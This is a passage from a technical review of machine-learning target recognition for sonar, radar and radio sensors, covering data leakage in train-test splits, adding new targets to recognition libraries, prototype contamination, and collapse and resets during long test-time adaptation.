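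Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect of having the same ship in both training and test data, using their own collection, UniqueShip, as well as DeepShip and an older collection called VTUAD. On UniqueShip, keeping each ship on one side of the split lowered accuracy from 83.7 to 65.0 per cent for one network and from 82.6 to 66.5 per cent for another. The second network then scored higher, so leakage can lead an engineer to choose the wrong network. Background noise can leak too, so they keep all background from the same day on one side of the split.

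Random splits also put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets for the other sensors. In the random split of the ship transmissions, 91 per cent of test signals came within a minute of a training signal from the same vessel. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, yet the standard split of the vehicle collection is random. The high scores Shaya found at familiar angles and sites also come from randomly held-out images, so part of the fall to 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees is probably due to losing near-duplicates. That loss does not explain the further fall to 26 per cent, because those tests share no angle with training.

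Even the sonar study, which split its data by recording, had some of the same vessels in its training and test sets. Of the 92 test recordings that Hu and colleagues could match to a named vessel, 68 came from vessels that were also in training. The AUROC against unseen ship types was 71.0 per cent for these vessels but only 54.3 per cent for new vessels of known types, so the score barely distinguished a new tanker from a ship of an unknown type.

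Leakage between the training and test sets raises a frozen model's accuracy in familiar conditions. This makes the loss in new conditions look larger, so adaptation seems to have more to recover. With a fair split, some of that loss would appear before the equipment or the water changed.

### What recordings add and what they lack

Recordings preserve the order in which signals arrive, and that order alone turned a gain from adaptation into a loss. They also contain changes that experimenters did not design. The frozen sonar model was 68.8 per cent accurate across the mostly simulated DeepShip scenes but 46.9 per cent accurate on ShipsEar, where the equipment, water and vessels all differed. Radar recordings revealed a reliance on background that adding noise to the same images might never have shown.

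Because such changes occur together, it is harder to tell from recordings which one caused an error. Artificial corruptions remain useful for isolating the cause, and the sonar study needed simulated hydrophones to check that its spectral correction worked.

The recordings cover few targets and places. DeepShip has four ship types, the WiFi studies have six and ten transmitters, and the ten-day test in the Istanbul Strait used one receiver and included 31 unknown vessels. DeepShip and UniqueShip both come from hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia in Canada, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other waters. Their labels rely on the identities that ships broadcast, so both datasets exclude vessels that hide theirs.

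Nobody in these recordings was trying to defeat the sensor. Abdul Razak and colleagues came closest to testing such an attack, with unknown vessels that claimed the identity of an enrolled vessel. A check against the claimed vessel's fingerprint caught the false claim in 97.9 per cent of runs when the identity was chosen at random, but in only 58.0 per cent when it belonged to the enrolled vessel that the unknown vessel most resembled. They did not test a transmitter that copies another vessel's fingerprint.

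## Experiments on adding new targets to a recognition library

A sensor that rejects an unknown target avoids misidentifying it, but will keep rejecting it unless the target is added to its recognition library. Class-incremental learning adds new classes to a classifier in stages, without retraining it from scratch. The new entry may describe the wrong thing, and adding it may make the classifier worse at recognizing older targets.

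### From rejected signals to a new class

Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, tested most of this process on radio signals from 24 types of drone. They trained a network on 18 types and kept the other six as unknowns. The full process has seven steps:

1. Reject a signal that fits no known class.
2. Store it.
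3. Cluster the stored signals once there are enough of them.
4. Decide which clusters are new classes.
5. Name them.
6. Add them to the classifier.
7. Check that the old classes still work.

The system first measures the Mahalanobis distance between a signal's features and the average features of each known drone. It rejects the signal if the smallest of these distances is more than three standard deviations above the average for that drone's training signals. If the distances follow a normal distribution, this rule also rejects about 0.13 per cent of signals from known drones, so a receiver that picks up 100,000 of them would store about 130 among the unknowns. It would store more if its surroundings had changed since training.

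The system clusters the stored signals in two ways, with various numbers of clusters. K-means assigns each signal to the nearest cluster centre, and a Gaussian mixture fits a cloud of adjustable shape to each cluster. Since there are no labels to compare the results with, a score decides between them:

Q = 0.4S + 0.3 CH/1000 + 0.2/(1 + DB) + 0.1V

S measures how much closer signals are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. CH compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, DB falls as clusters become tighter and further apart, and V is the share of the variation that the clusters explain. K-means scored highest, at 0.770, compared with 0.682 for the mixture. More than half of its score came from CH, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of signals. With ten times as many signals, the other three terms would barely affect the score, so the weights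 suit only a store of about this size.

The winning clusters had a purity of 0.921, meaning that 92.1 per cent of signals belonged to the most common drone in their cluster. But drone types 19 and 22 were each split between two clusters. Liu and colleagues attribute the type 19 split to the drone's different modes (hovering, recording and navigating), which produce different radio signals, and the type 22 split to changes in the radio channel or surroundings. Splits like these do not lower purity, which would be 1 even if every signal had its own cluster.

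An operator who treated these clusters as separate classes would count too many kinds of drone. That error is fairly easy to fix by giving the entries the same name. Separating two drones that share an entry is harder, because someone has to go back to the stored signals. Two entries may even represent a drone with two modes better than a single entry would, because the average of two very different signals can resemble neither.

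The fourth step, which keeps clusters that exceed a minimum purity and fall within a range of sizes, is the weakest for a sensor working alone. Calculating purity normally requires the true labels, which a deployed receiver doesn't have. It needs an operator, or a substitute such as a camera sighting, to establish that a cluster is one new drone.

### Incomplete intercepts and the operator

Receivers that listen for radars have a further problem because the signals they intercept are imperfect examples. Courtat and colleagues, writing for Thales in April 2026, explain that the receiver misses some pulses with an unknown probability, that each intercept is shorter than the waveform it is supposed to represent, and that in a crowded area it may include pulses from other radars.

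Suppose a radar sends a pulse every millisecond and the receiver misses 30 per cent of pulses at random. Then 70 per cent of the measured gaps last one millisecond, 21 per cent last two, and the rest last longer. The average is 1.43 milliseconds, so a prototype built from average gaps would contain a gap that the radar never uses. If a radar switches between search and tracking patterns, short intercepts can also split it into several clusters, as with the drones.

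Courtat and colleagues warn that models trained without accounting for these defects often perform badly. They want operators to confirm each new class before the next mission and, if possible, to label it. Their radio tool suggests a few waveforms similar to an unknown signal, and the operator decides whether the signal is one of them. The operator can also group signals and correct mistakes before adding an entry.

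This arrangement works well for splits and mixtures, because an operator may have information that the receiver lacks. But the same paper describes operators as fewer and under a growing workload. A tool that keeps proposing doubtful clusters would give them more work.

A confirmed entry does not automatically help other receivers either, because each sensor's library contains signatures specific to that sensor. A national database describes the same target by different parameters. Thales has tools that translate the database into a sensor's library, but the translation is incomplete.

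### Three ways to add the class

The simplest method stores a prototype of the new target and changes nothing else. Courtat and colleagues say that comparing signatures this way guarantees that their tool does not get worse as its library grows, though they give no test results. The old entries do stay the same, but some signals from old targets can now be mistaken for the new one. Suppose a known target's feature values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new prototype is added at 2. The boundary between them is at 1, so about 16 per cent of the known target's signals are now given the new target's name.

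A second method, the one Haigh proposed for radio and radar, retrains only the last layer. Freezing the rest of the network does not prevent forgetting. In ordinary training, the loss is −ln p for the correct class, and its slope with respect to each class score a_k is

p_k − 1 if k is the correct class, and p_k otherwise

If all the training signals come from new drones, no old drone is ever the correct class. The loss then has a positive slope with respect to every old drone's score, so each training step lowers those scores. Eventually the classifier stops identifying any signal as an old drone.

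Ridge regression avoids this by calculating the last layer in one go:

W = (Σ zzᵀ + γI)⁻¹ Σ zyᵀ

Here z is an example's feature vector, y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0s for the others, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Both sums run over the examples, so a sensor can keep the sums and discard the examples. Adding a new class's examples to the sums gives exactly the same result as training on all the old and new examples together. This works only if the network that computes z never changes.

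The third method retrains with some stored examples of the old classes. Liu and colleagues used 60 signals from each new drone and varied how many they stored from each old one.

| Stored signals per old drone | Training signals in total | Accuracy on 18 old drones | Accuracy on 6 new drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 360 | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 450 | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 540 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

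Storing ninety signals entirely prevented forgetting, which was otherwise complete. The size of the effect is convincing, but it comes from a single update with one fixed choice of unknown drones. The 98 per cent accuracy on new drones is harder to interpret. If the training labels came from the clusters, and the filter left their purity at 0.921, a classifier that reproduced the clusters perfectly would identify only about 92 per cent of the signals correctly. The reported accuracy may therefore measure agreement with the clusters rather than correct identification.

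The stored signals cannot be used to test the classifier on the old classes, because it has just trained on them. A separate test set needs more than five signals per drone. If accuracy on one drone had fallen to 90 per cent, the classifier would still have a 59 per cent chance of identifying all five correctly. With 29 signals, the chance of seeing at least one error would be 95 per cent. The sensor should also keep the previous version of the classifier so that it can revert if the new one fails the test.

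### Radar accuracy after each update

In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning for Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2025) added radar targets using only five images of each. They used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten ground targets. Their method, DILHyFS, trains its network on four types and then keeps it fixed. It expands each image's 512 features to 10,000 with a fixed random matrix and calculates the last layer by a form of ridge regression. The method discards the images but still needs a lot of memory, because it keeps a running sum of 100 million numbers, about 400 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

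The table gives overall accuracy in per cent as the number of known types grows. ODF is an earlier radar method designed to keep the features of different classes apart. iCaRL is a general method that stores old examples and trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs.

| Types known | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DILHyFS | 94.5 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
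| ODF | 99.7 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 83.5 | 79.4 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| iCaRL | 99.5 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 53.6 | 52.1 |

DILHyFS is clearly the best after six additions, but ODF is better for a sensor that needs only one or two. DILHyFS fell less (10.9 points compared with 34.9) partly because it started lower.

Overall accuracy does not show whether the old or the new targets suffered, which is what an operator most needs to know. DILHyFS scored 80.2 per cent after the first addition. Suppose all types supplied equally many test images. If the four old types kept their 94.5 per cent accuracy, the new type was only about 23 per cent accurate, which is a failure to learn. If the new type was always right, accuracy on the old ones had fallen to about 75 per cent, which is forgetting and needs a different repair.

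The result for any single new target also depends heavily on which targets are already in the library. In a second set-up with a different class order, DILHyFS scored 95.9 per cent after the first addition, compared with 80.2 per cent in the first set-up. After all six additions it scored 84.0 per cent, almost the same as in the first set-up.

Karantaidis and colleagues also added types of ship and aircraft from other collections to the ground vehicles, and accuracy fell from 94.8 to 73.7 per cent. Some of that fall is due to the larger number of classes. They also suspect that the features, which the network learned from vehicles and which stay fixed when new targets are added, don't adapt well to such different images.

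In *Distribution Modeling and GenAI-Assisted Projection for SAR Incremental Learning*, Huang, Gao and Akbari (2025) let the network change as they added the MSTAR target types two at a time. They used 200 stored images and additional examples of earlier types from a generative model. Each update changes the network's features, so the sums previously computed for ridge regression no longer apply. To correct them, the method passes the same images through the old and new networks and estimates a matrix that converts old features into new ones.

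| Types known | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on all types together | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 94.8 | 91.1 |
| iCaRL | 99.7 | 94.4 | 88.3 | 72.4 | 62.9 |

The first row shows that accuracy falls by about two points even when the network trains on everything at once, because ten types are harder to tell apart than two. The new method loses another six points because it learns in stages. iCaRL's final accuracy of 62.9 per cent implies that it averaged between 54 and 79 per cent on the eight earlier types, again assuming equal numbers of test images per type.

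Final accuracy depended heavily on the last layer. It was 80.2 per cent with nearest prototypes, 81.6 with an ordinary trained layer and 91.1 with ridge regression. Updates took 6 minutes at the first stage and 19 at the fifth on a desktop graphics card. Huang and colleagues also added four ship types to all ten vehicles in one step, and accuracy fell from 98.2 to 92.5 per cent. Joint training reached 95.9 per cent.

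MSTAR is an easy test for both studies because its training and test images were taken at similar depression angles, 17 and 15 degrees. Shaya's much larger losses came when the angles differed by 15 degrees or more.

### Small additions to a frozen network

*P-SER* (Wang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) separated training and test data by viewing direction, which makes the test fairer. The radar measures a range profile, the strength of the echo at each distance along a ship. The classes were seven types of ship and three groups of reflectors whose strong echoes can resemble a ship's.

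P-SER freezes the main network and gives each update a small adapter, which computes a correction A(h) to the network's features h:

A(h) = W_up φ(W_down h)

W_down reduces the 512 features to 32, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to 512. An adapter has about 33,000 parameters, compared with 11 million in the main network. P-SER also estimates the positions of a ship's strongest reflecting points and uses its apparent size and layout as a reference that changes less with viewing direction. P-SER stores no old profiles. Accuracy in simulation, in per cent, was as follows.

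| Classes known | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full P-SER | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| Adapters only | 83.4 | 82.4 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| None of its components | 83.4 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

The adapters reduced the total loss from 37 points to 20, and the full method reduced it to 15. Part of the full method's lead existed before any update, because the physical reference raised the starting accuracy by 13 points.

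Forgetting still occurs even though the main network and all the old adapters are frozen, because the new adapter changes the features of every input, including old ships. On real radar measurements of six classes, accuracy after four updates was 76.9 per cent, and many of the errors were earlier ships misclassified as later classes.

When Wang and colleagues added the same eight simulated classes in two updates instead of eight, final accuracy was 88.7 per cent instead of 81.4. An operator could therefore save up several new targets and add them in one update, but the sensor would not be able to recognise them until then. The updates also used thousands of labelled profiles per class, far more than a sensor is likely to collect in a few encounters.

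Reserving separate parameters for each update can prevent forgetting completely. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, did this for radar pulses and radio transmitters. After learning one group of classes, their method freezes the most useful parameters and records them in a mask. When it learns later groups, it can use those parameters but not change them.

In use, the receiver can apply the right mask only if the signal's group is already known, as it was assumed to be in the tests. Choosing among five drone controllers in a known group is easier than choosing among all of them, and an unfamiliar signal doesn't come with a group label. The designer also has to guess the number of future updates, because the groups share the network. With three groups, each usually got a third.

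The same classifier can leave a signal unclassified when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On one set of simulated radar pulses, this improved recall by up to 46 per cent in the heaviest noise. But the threshold was the same at all noise levels, so the classifier may have left most of the noisiest signals unclassified.

### Scenes that are almost all background

Forgetting can be severe even when no new classes are added. In *Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find satellites and other objects in simulated images from space. Most objects cover less than 0.005 per cent of an image. They trained it on 500 images and then on the next 500, in which viewing angles and lighting had changed.

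Each training update sums the adjustments computed from every part of an image. When nearly every part is empty, most of these adjustments fit the network to the new background, which also shifts the features it computes for objects. Keeping the final layers unchanged cannot fully compensate for this shift. If the output is h(f(x)), where f computes the features and h represents the final layers, a change Δf in the features still changes the output by roughly h′(f)Δf.

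Zhang and colleagues therefore penalised changes in both the features and the outputs relative to a frozen copy of the earlier detector. The table gives the mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when the detector finds more objects and falls when it makes more false detections.

| Training | First 500 images | Next 500 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set only | 47.9 | 31.5 |
| Both sets together | 47.1 | 38.1 |
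| One after the other, no protection | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| Outputs held steady | 37.8 | 36.8 |
| Features held steady | 30.7 | 42.5 |
| Both held steady | 44.2 | 41.0 |
| EWC | 21.3 | 46.7 |

EWC, the kind of penalty that EATA uses, resists changes to important parameters. Here it did worse on the old images than no protection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the background also distorts the estimate of which parameters are important.

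The explanation that features shift is plausible but incomplete, because holding only the features steady lowered the score on old targets from 34.3 to 30.7. The choice of training images had a larger effect than the penalties. Without selecting or editing the images, the detector found practically nothing. Discarding empty patches raised the score on old targets to 18.4, and also pasting in extra objects to balance the two sets raised it to 34.3.

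Each test set had only 50 images, so small differences mean little. A further experiment with three sets is hard to use because seven of the method's eight scores on the first two sets are identical to those of joint training in the two-set experiment, probably because of a copying error. Even so, a sonar that records mostly empty water should avoid updating its feature network on whatever data arrives.

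### How wrong samples move a prototype

The radar experiments gave every new example its correct label. In the field, the examples may come from an impure cluster or from the classifier's own answers. If a share e of the samples added to a prototype is wrong, the prototype settles at

m = (1 − e)μ + eν

where μ is the true target's mean and ν is the mean of the wrong samples. With e = 0.2 and means 5 units apart, the prototype moves 1 unit.

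That changes what the sensor accepts. For example, suppose the true target is at 0 and the other is at 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor accepts anything within three standard deviations of the prototype.

| Prototype | Accepted range | True target accepted | Other target accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | −3 to 3 | 99.7% | 2.3% |
| Contaminated, old standard deviation | −2 to 4 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
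| Contaminated, recalculated standard deviation | −5.7 to 7.7 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

In the second row, the sensor accepts the wrong target seven times as often. The third row is much worse because the contaminated samples have a variance of 1 + e(1 − e) × 5², or 5, so the standard deviation more than doubles and the entry covers both targets. The drone system could fail in this way because it recalculates its averages, covariances and thresholds after each update. The sensor would still recognise nearly all of the true target's signals, so a check that used only those signals would not reveal the problem.

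The share e can also reinforce itself if the prototype keeps learning from every signal it accepts. When the prototype starts from the clean entry in the table and updates in small steps, with the standard deviation still at 1, it settles only 0.07 units from the true value if both targets are equally common. If the other target is four times as common, each wrong signal moves the prototype closer to that target, so it accepts more wrong signals, until it ends up almost at 5. Entries for rare targets are therefore the most at risk, and these often matter most to a military user.

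A median resists contamination better than an average, for the same reason that ordered statistics help a radar detector. When 20 per cent of the samples are wrong, the median in this example moves 0.32 units, while the average moves 1. Accepting only samples that an operator has confirmed breaks the feedback loop, but operators also make mistakes, and an entry then improves only as fast as they can confirm samples.

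### Changing the memory instead of the network

A system with a frozen network can recognize new targets by using an external memory that people edit. *Online Learning via Memory* (2024) tested this on aerial photographs with 18 classes of object, such as ships, storage tanks and container cranes. A detector first draws boxes around possible objects. A separate network, the encoder, converts the picture to features and finds similar scenes in the memory. The system then compares each box with the labelled objects in those scenes and gives it the label of the closest match.

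Adding the memory raised an off-the-shelf detector's mean average precision from 0.8 to 1.2. Changing the other parts had a much larger effect.

| Source of the boxes | Encoder | Images in memory | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-the-shelf detector | Off the shelf | 10 per class | 1.2 |
| Detector trained on these aerial images | Off the shelf | 10 per class | 12.7 |
| Detector trained on these aerial images | Further trained on memory images | 10 per class | 21.8 |
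| Detector trained on these aerial images | Further trained on memory images | Up to 250 per class | 27.4 |

A memory cannot label an object unless the detector draws a box around it. The best detector had already learned to find these kinds of object, although its class labels were removed, so the score of 27.4 is closer to an upper limit than to the score expected in a new place. Even then, container cranes and helipads scored zero. The gain from further training shows how far the frozen encoder fell short, and the training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

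*SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar memory to a language model that also accepts images. For each radar image of a vehicle, the system retrieves the most similar stored images with their labels and measurements, and the language model uses them in its answer. The encoder first needed further training on radar images, because encoders trained on ordinary photographs often represent radar images poorly.

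The closest stored image showed the right type of target 77.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of the closest five did so 93.5 per cent of the time. The memory barely changed classification accuracy, which was 99.24 per cent with it and 99.04 per cent without it. It helped more with measurements, reducing the average error in a vehicle's weight from 0.53 to 0.43 tonnes.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that adding entries to the memory can replace some retraining. Their experiment does not test this, because every target type in the test was also in the training data. They also divided the images at random, so many test images probably had near-duplicates in the memory. Even with that advantage, the closest match was wrong in more than a fifth of cases, which suggests the method would do poorly on targets that the encoder was not trained on.

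Users can also define a target in words. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a recogniser from the US laboratory Draper. Just before using it, users type a few sentences about each target, supply a few pictures, or do both. Its model has learned from large collections of ordinary images and text to place pictures and matching descriptions close together in one feature space. In one example, the recogniser picked out two medical trucks from a row of otherwise similar trucks.

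The main test used video of 410 unexploded munitions, of six types and in 21 layouts, filmed by a drone flying 8 to 10 metres above a runway. The system correctly identified 68 per cent of them without training on these types. The share ranged from 95 per cent for a small round bomb, described as like a baseball, to 28 per cent for 155-millimetre artillery shells.

The system often mistook the shells for other munitions because their description, olive-coloured and cylindrical, also fit several of those. Another small round bomb sometimes went undetected, possibly because it was the same colour as the runway, and a better description of its type could not have corrected that. Adding a description does not make the network forget, but the system can match the new description to objects it would previously have matched to an older one, as can also happen with a new prototype.

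A score of 68 per cent with no training is useful to someone who needs to add a visible target today, especially if a person checks the results. The approach is less promising for sonar and intercepted radio. Few people could describe in words how two propellers sound different, and training a model on photographs and captions does little to connect such words with sounds. Example recordings would avoid the need for descriptions, but recognition would still depend on the frozen features. If those features are the same for two targets, neither descriptions nor more stored examples can separate them.

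## Experiments on long deployments: collapse, resets and monitoring

A sonar that updated its classifier after every 64 five-second clips would make almost 100,000 updates in a year. An error too small to notice in one update can build up over that many updates. The worst result is collapse, in which the model assigns almost every input to the same class or few classes.

### How a model ends up with one answer

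TENT and EATA lower the entropy of a model's predictions, which is lowest, at zero, when the model gives one class a probability of 1. A model that labels every clip a tanker with probability 1 therefore scores better on this objective than an accurate model that assigns lower probabilities to its answers.

A small example shows how a working classifier can get there. Suppose it computes one score s for each clip, takes p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability of a tanker, and can adapt only by adding an offset b to every score. Lowering the entropy then moves b in proportion to the average of

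s p(1 − p)

over all clips, so tankers push b up and cargo ships push it down. Suppose tankers score +1 and cargo ships −1, which means every answer is correct with 73 per cent confidence, and 60 per cent of the clips come from tankers. The average push is +0.04. As b rises, the cargo ships' scores approach zero and push back less. When b reaches 1, the push has tripled to 0.13 and the cargo ships are on the boundary. Beyond that they push b upwards too, and the classifier calls every clip a tanker.

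Every answer was correct when this collapse began. With scores of +2.5 and −2.5, which correspond to 92 per cent confidence, the same traffic moves b only to about 0.46, where the pushes balance and every answer stays correct. If both types are equally common, the balance is stable above 82 per cent confidence. Below that, any small excess of one type grows. Difficult conditions make collapse more likely because they lower confidence.

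*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example in which adaptation first helps and then fails. One coordinate separates two classes, and the corruption adds noise mostly along another. With moderate noise, TENT finds a good boundary and keeps it. With stronger noise, accuracy rises at first, but the boundary keeps turning until it divides the inputs by the noisy coordinate instead. The inputs are more spread out in that direction, so more of them lie far from the boundary, and the model becomes more confident while its accuracy falls.

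Early errors also affect which inputs the model learns from later. Maharana and colleagues describe how pseudo-labels become less accurate as updates continue. EATA skips uncertain predictions, but if an update makes a wrong prediction more confident, that prediction can then pass the filter and contribute to later updates.

### Why one test found collapse and another did not

Guha Majumdar and Saha ran batch statistics, TENT and EATA through 256 consecutive batches of CIFAR-10-C without resetting the model. Each block of 32 batches had one type of corruption at the highest severity. There were six types, two of which appeared twice. No method collapsed. TENT was 74.4 per cent accurate on the first block of Gaussian noise and 76.4 per cent on the second.

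This is a mild test. The batch-statistics method carries nothing over between batches and scored exactly the same on both blocks, so the second block probably repeated the first block's images. TENT may have benefited from having already adapted to them. The reported percentages are also consistent with batches of 64, which would make the whole stream only about 16,000 images long.

Press and colleagues used streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images, or about 117,000 batches. Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one fades as the other grows. They chose the strengths to keep the frozen model's accuracy near 34 per cent throughout the easy stream, 17 per cent throughout the medium stream and 2 per cent throughout the hard stream. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Its first column gives results on an older test that joins the most severe versions of all 15 ImageNet-C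 corruptions end to end.

| Method | 750,000 images | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| EATA without its penalty, reset every 1,000 batches | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

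Press and colleagues count any fall below the frozen model as collapse. By that measure EATA does not collapse in this table, but it did on the medium stream when the network was a vision transformer instead, scoring 38.5 per cent against the frozen model's 42.0. The batch statistics method never collapsed, because it has no memory in which errors could accumulate.

Length explains only part of the conflict with the 256-batch test. Press and colleagues also ran TENT on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images, and it did not collapse there either. The difficulty of the task seems to matter more. TENT starts from a model that uses batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, that model's accuracy is about 80 per cent at the highest severity, so TENT mostly reinforces correct answers. On the long ImageNet streams, the starting accuracy is 43 per cent or less. The CIFAR-10 batches are also more balanced. A shuffled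 batch of 64 images contains about six of each class, while 64 ImageNet images can cover at most 64 of the 1,000 classes.

When the task is hard, the length of the stream matters. EATA without its penalty scored 43.8 per cent on the 750,000 images but 1.1 per cent on the medium stream, which is ten times as long and about equally difficult for the frozen model. Both studies shuffled the classes, but Zhou and colleagues found that closely related inputs, such as clips of one ship, can make TENT collapse much sooner.

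### What a reset throws away

Resetting to the source model every 1,000 batches gave the best result in all four columns of the table. Resetting works because accuracy rises quickly, peaking after about 200 batches on individual corruptions, and then falls more slowly. The interval made little difference unless it was short. In a separate test, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7 per cent with one every 1,000 and 46.4 per cent with one every 2,000.

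A full reset also discards corrections that were still right. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared accuracy on the hard streams in the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40 per cent of periodic resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 percentage points on average, and the rest raised it by an average of 4.3 points. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about two points at first and helped only by preventing collapse later. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy. For the sonar with 64 clips per batch, recovery would take 19 hours.

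If the sonar has a new hydrophone, every reset restores a model that has never adapted to it. A reset also deletes any target that operators have added since approval, unless the stored copy includes that target.

### Resetting part of the network when collapse seems near

Lim and colleagues propose a reset that depends on the model's predictions. For each batch, their method averages the class scores over all images, converts the averages into probabilities p̂_c and computes the concentration

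C = Σ_c p̂_c ln p̂_c

This is entropy with its sign reversed, so C rises as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes. The method resets the model when C rises above its running average C̄. After each reset, C̄ restarts at a high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can occur.

The share of layers that the method restores to their source values is

r = r₀ + λ(C − C̄)

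up to a maximum of 1, where r₀ is the smallest share allowed and λ sets how fast the share grows. It starts from the output, because wrong labels tend to corrupt the last layers first. With 15 layers and r = 0.5, it restores the last eight. A penalty like EATA's then pulls important parameters towards their past average values, so the model recovers some of what the reset removed.

The main tests used the streams from Press and colleagues. Another test repeated four ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, chosen because the frozen model was less than 10 per cent accurate on them. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ROID, an adaptation method that continually blends the adapted parameters with those of the source model.

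| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Four corruptions, repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 38.0 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 37.2 |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 41.6 |

The paper's headline improvement of 44 per cent is the rise from 15.4 to 22.2 on the hard streams. On the other streams and two further benchmarks, selective resets beat periodic ones by 0.5 to 4.4 points. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on part of a hard stream, which may have favoured their method on the hard streams. The timing and scope of the resets both contributed to the improvement. On a smaller set of streams, the full method averaged 38.3 per cent, compared with 35.9 with a fixed interval and 35.4 when every reset restored the whole network. The time per batch rose from 0.125 to 0.2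 seconds, which is still easily fast enough for a sonar.

Implementation details can determine whether a method collapses. EATA scored 8.7 per cent on the hard streams when Press and colleagues ran it. When Lim and colleagues ran it, it scored 0.8 per cent, which was lower than the frozen model's score.

The concentration C also rises when a batch contains similar inputs. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is useful then too, because a lopsided batch produces a misleading update, and their method kept its lead when classes arrived unevenly. Sonar is a harder case because one ship can fill a batch after a period of mixed traffic. C then jumps, and the model might reset so often that it barely adapts. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) uses a reset trigger that depends less on current traffic. The method periodically reclassifies a stored bank of samples and checks whether too many fall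 into one class. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) runs two adapting models and resets either one when a label-free estimate of its reliability drops.

Many methods try to avoid resets by taking their pseudo-labels from a teacher, a steadier copy of the model that is usually a running average of the adapting one. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) attributes to Maharana and colleagues the view that this design prevents collapse, and disputes it. On test streams repeated 20 times, an averaged teacher only postponed collapse, while a teacher with fixed parameters prevented it. This is consistent with how averaging works. If the teacher keeps 99.9 per cent of its old value at each batch, the source model's share of the average halves every 693 batches.

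### How a simulated stream compares with months of service

A sonar that records one clip every five seconds would take 14 months to record 7.5 million clips. A camera running at 25 frames a second produces that many frames in three and a half days. The long streams therefore contain a realistic number of updates for a sonar, and a method that collapses on them is a poor choice for a year-long deployment at sea.

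Surviving these test streams is weaker evidence about how a method will perform at sea than failing them, because the streams omit many of the changes that a deployed sensor meets. They reuse 50,000 photographs about 150 times each, with different crops and corruptions. The difficulty stays constant, the classes appear in shuffled order, and every object belongs to a known class. A year at sea, by contrast, includes quiet weeks, seasonal changes in the water, marine growth on the hydrophone and types of ship that the classifier never learned.

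Whether periodic resets help can depend on the timing of changes. On one hard stream where the corruption changed at regular intervals, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0 per cent. When Lim and colleagues made the duration of each corruption random, the same resets lowered accuracy from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent. Selective resets gave between 21 and 22 per cent in both cases.

### Signs of failure that need no labels

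An input-drift test compares recent inputs, or the features computed from them, with those recorded before deployment, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, note that designers usually set this threshold once, as a compromise between false alarms and late detection, and keep it. A drift test measures change, whether or not the change causes errors, so it can keep raising alarms about a new hydrophone after the model has adapted to it. It can also miss a submarine that has begun to sound like a cargo ship, because the submarine's clips look ordinary. The model may misclassify those clips with high confidence.

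A sensor can also monitor its average confidence, but lowering entropy raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. In the example of tankers and cargo ships, average confidence is 73 per cent when every answer is correct and approaches 100 per cent after the collapse.

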